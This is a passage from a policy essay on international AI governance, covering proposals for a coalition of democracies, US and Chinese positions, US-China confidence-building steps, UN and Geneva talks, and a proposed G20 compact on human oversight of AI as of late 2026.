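These measures are much easier to adopt than a treaty, and some are already in operation, but they would let the race continue. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic draws other companies into the race towards superintelligence by taking part in it, and considers even its best safety practices far too weak. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and benefits from limits on its Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check his claims about risk and China against other evidence,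 but it does not make them false. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed in September that the industry should slow down, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei favors an international coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Members would deny the equipment to adversaries and admit other countries that met their standards, so that staying outside would become steadily less attractive.

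Critics of this approach point to the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look aggressive to the other. China could reasonably see a coalition that withholds chips and builds AI weapons as an attempt to defeat it, and speed up its own work in response. Hatz adds that a club of advanced countries could deepen inequality between states, a complaint that many governments already make about the NPT. The NPT at least included both superpowers. A coalition without China could help its members guard against terrorists, but it could not slow the race that Amodei describes. Amodei would reply that an agreement with Beijing is unlikely whatever democracies do, and that they will bargain better from a position of strength. The history of nuclear talks partly supports both sides. Moscow rejected a plan that would have preserved the American lead, and serious limits came only after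 the two powers were roughly equal.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

The American government opposes a slowdown. President Trump rejected calls for one in September because he feared losing ground to China, Homeland Security News Wire reported. A year earlier, his science adviser had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any central international control of AI. But calls for new restrictions are increasing in Washington as the balance of power there is about to change, Lotz reports. A letter in July 2026 sought government-backed methods, developed with other countries, for verifying a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

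China has expressed more support for international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and in 2025 its premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither proposal included a limit on training. China gives up little by supporting cooperation in general terms while it is behind in AI, and rules against exclusive groups would weaken American export controls. No one has yet tested whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

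In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one narrow point, that people rather than AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments build on this in stages. They would first set up hotlines and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. A channel for reporting AI incidents, which belongs to the first stage, could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not restrict what either side builds.

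In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments on AI, but neither can bind a state. Secretary-General António Guterres had also called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Geneva conference on these weapons missed that date in November and gave itself two more years. The conference works by consensus, so a few military powers could block all the others, and a limit on general AI would require those same powers to give up much more.

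The most recent proposal came from Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who on 30 November 2026 called on governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which the coalition of democracies would leave out at first. But it decides by consensus and has no inspectors, so the compact can go no further than the United States and China will accept.
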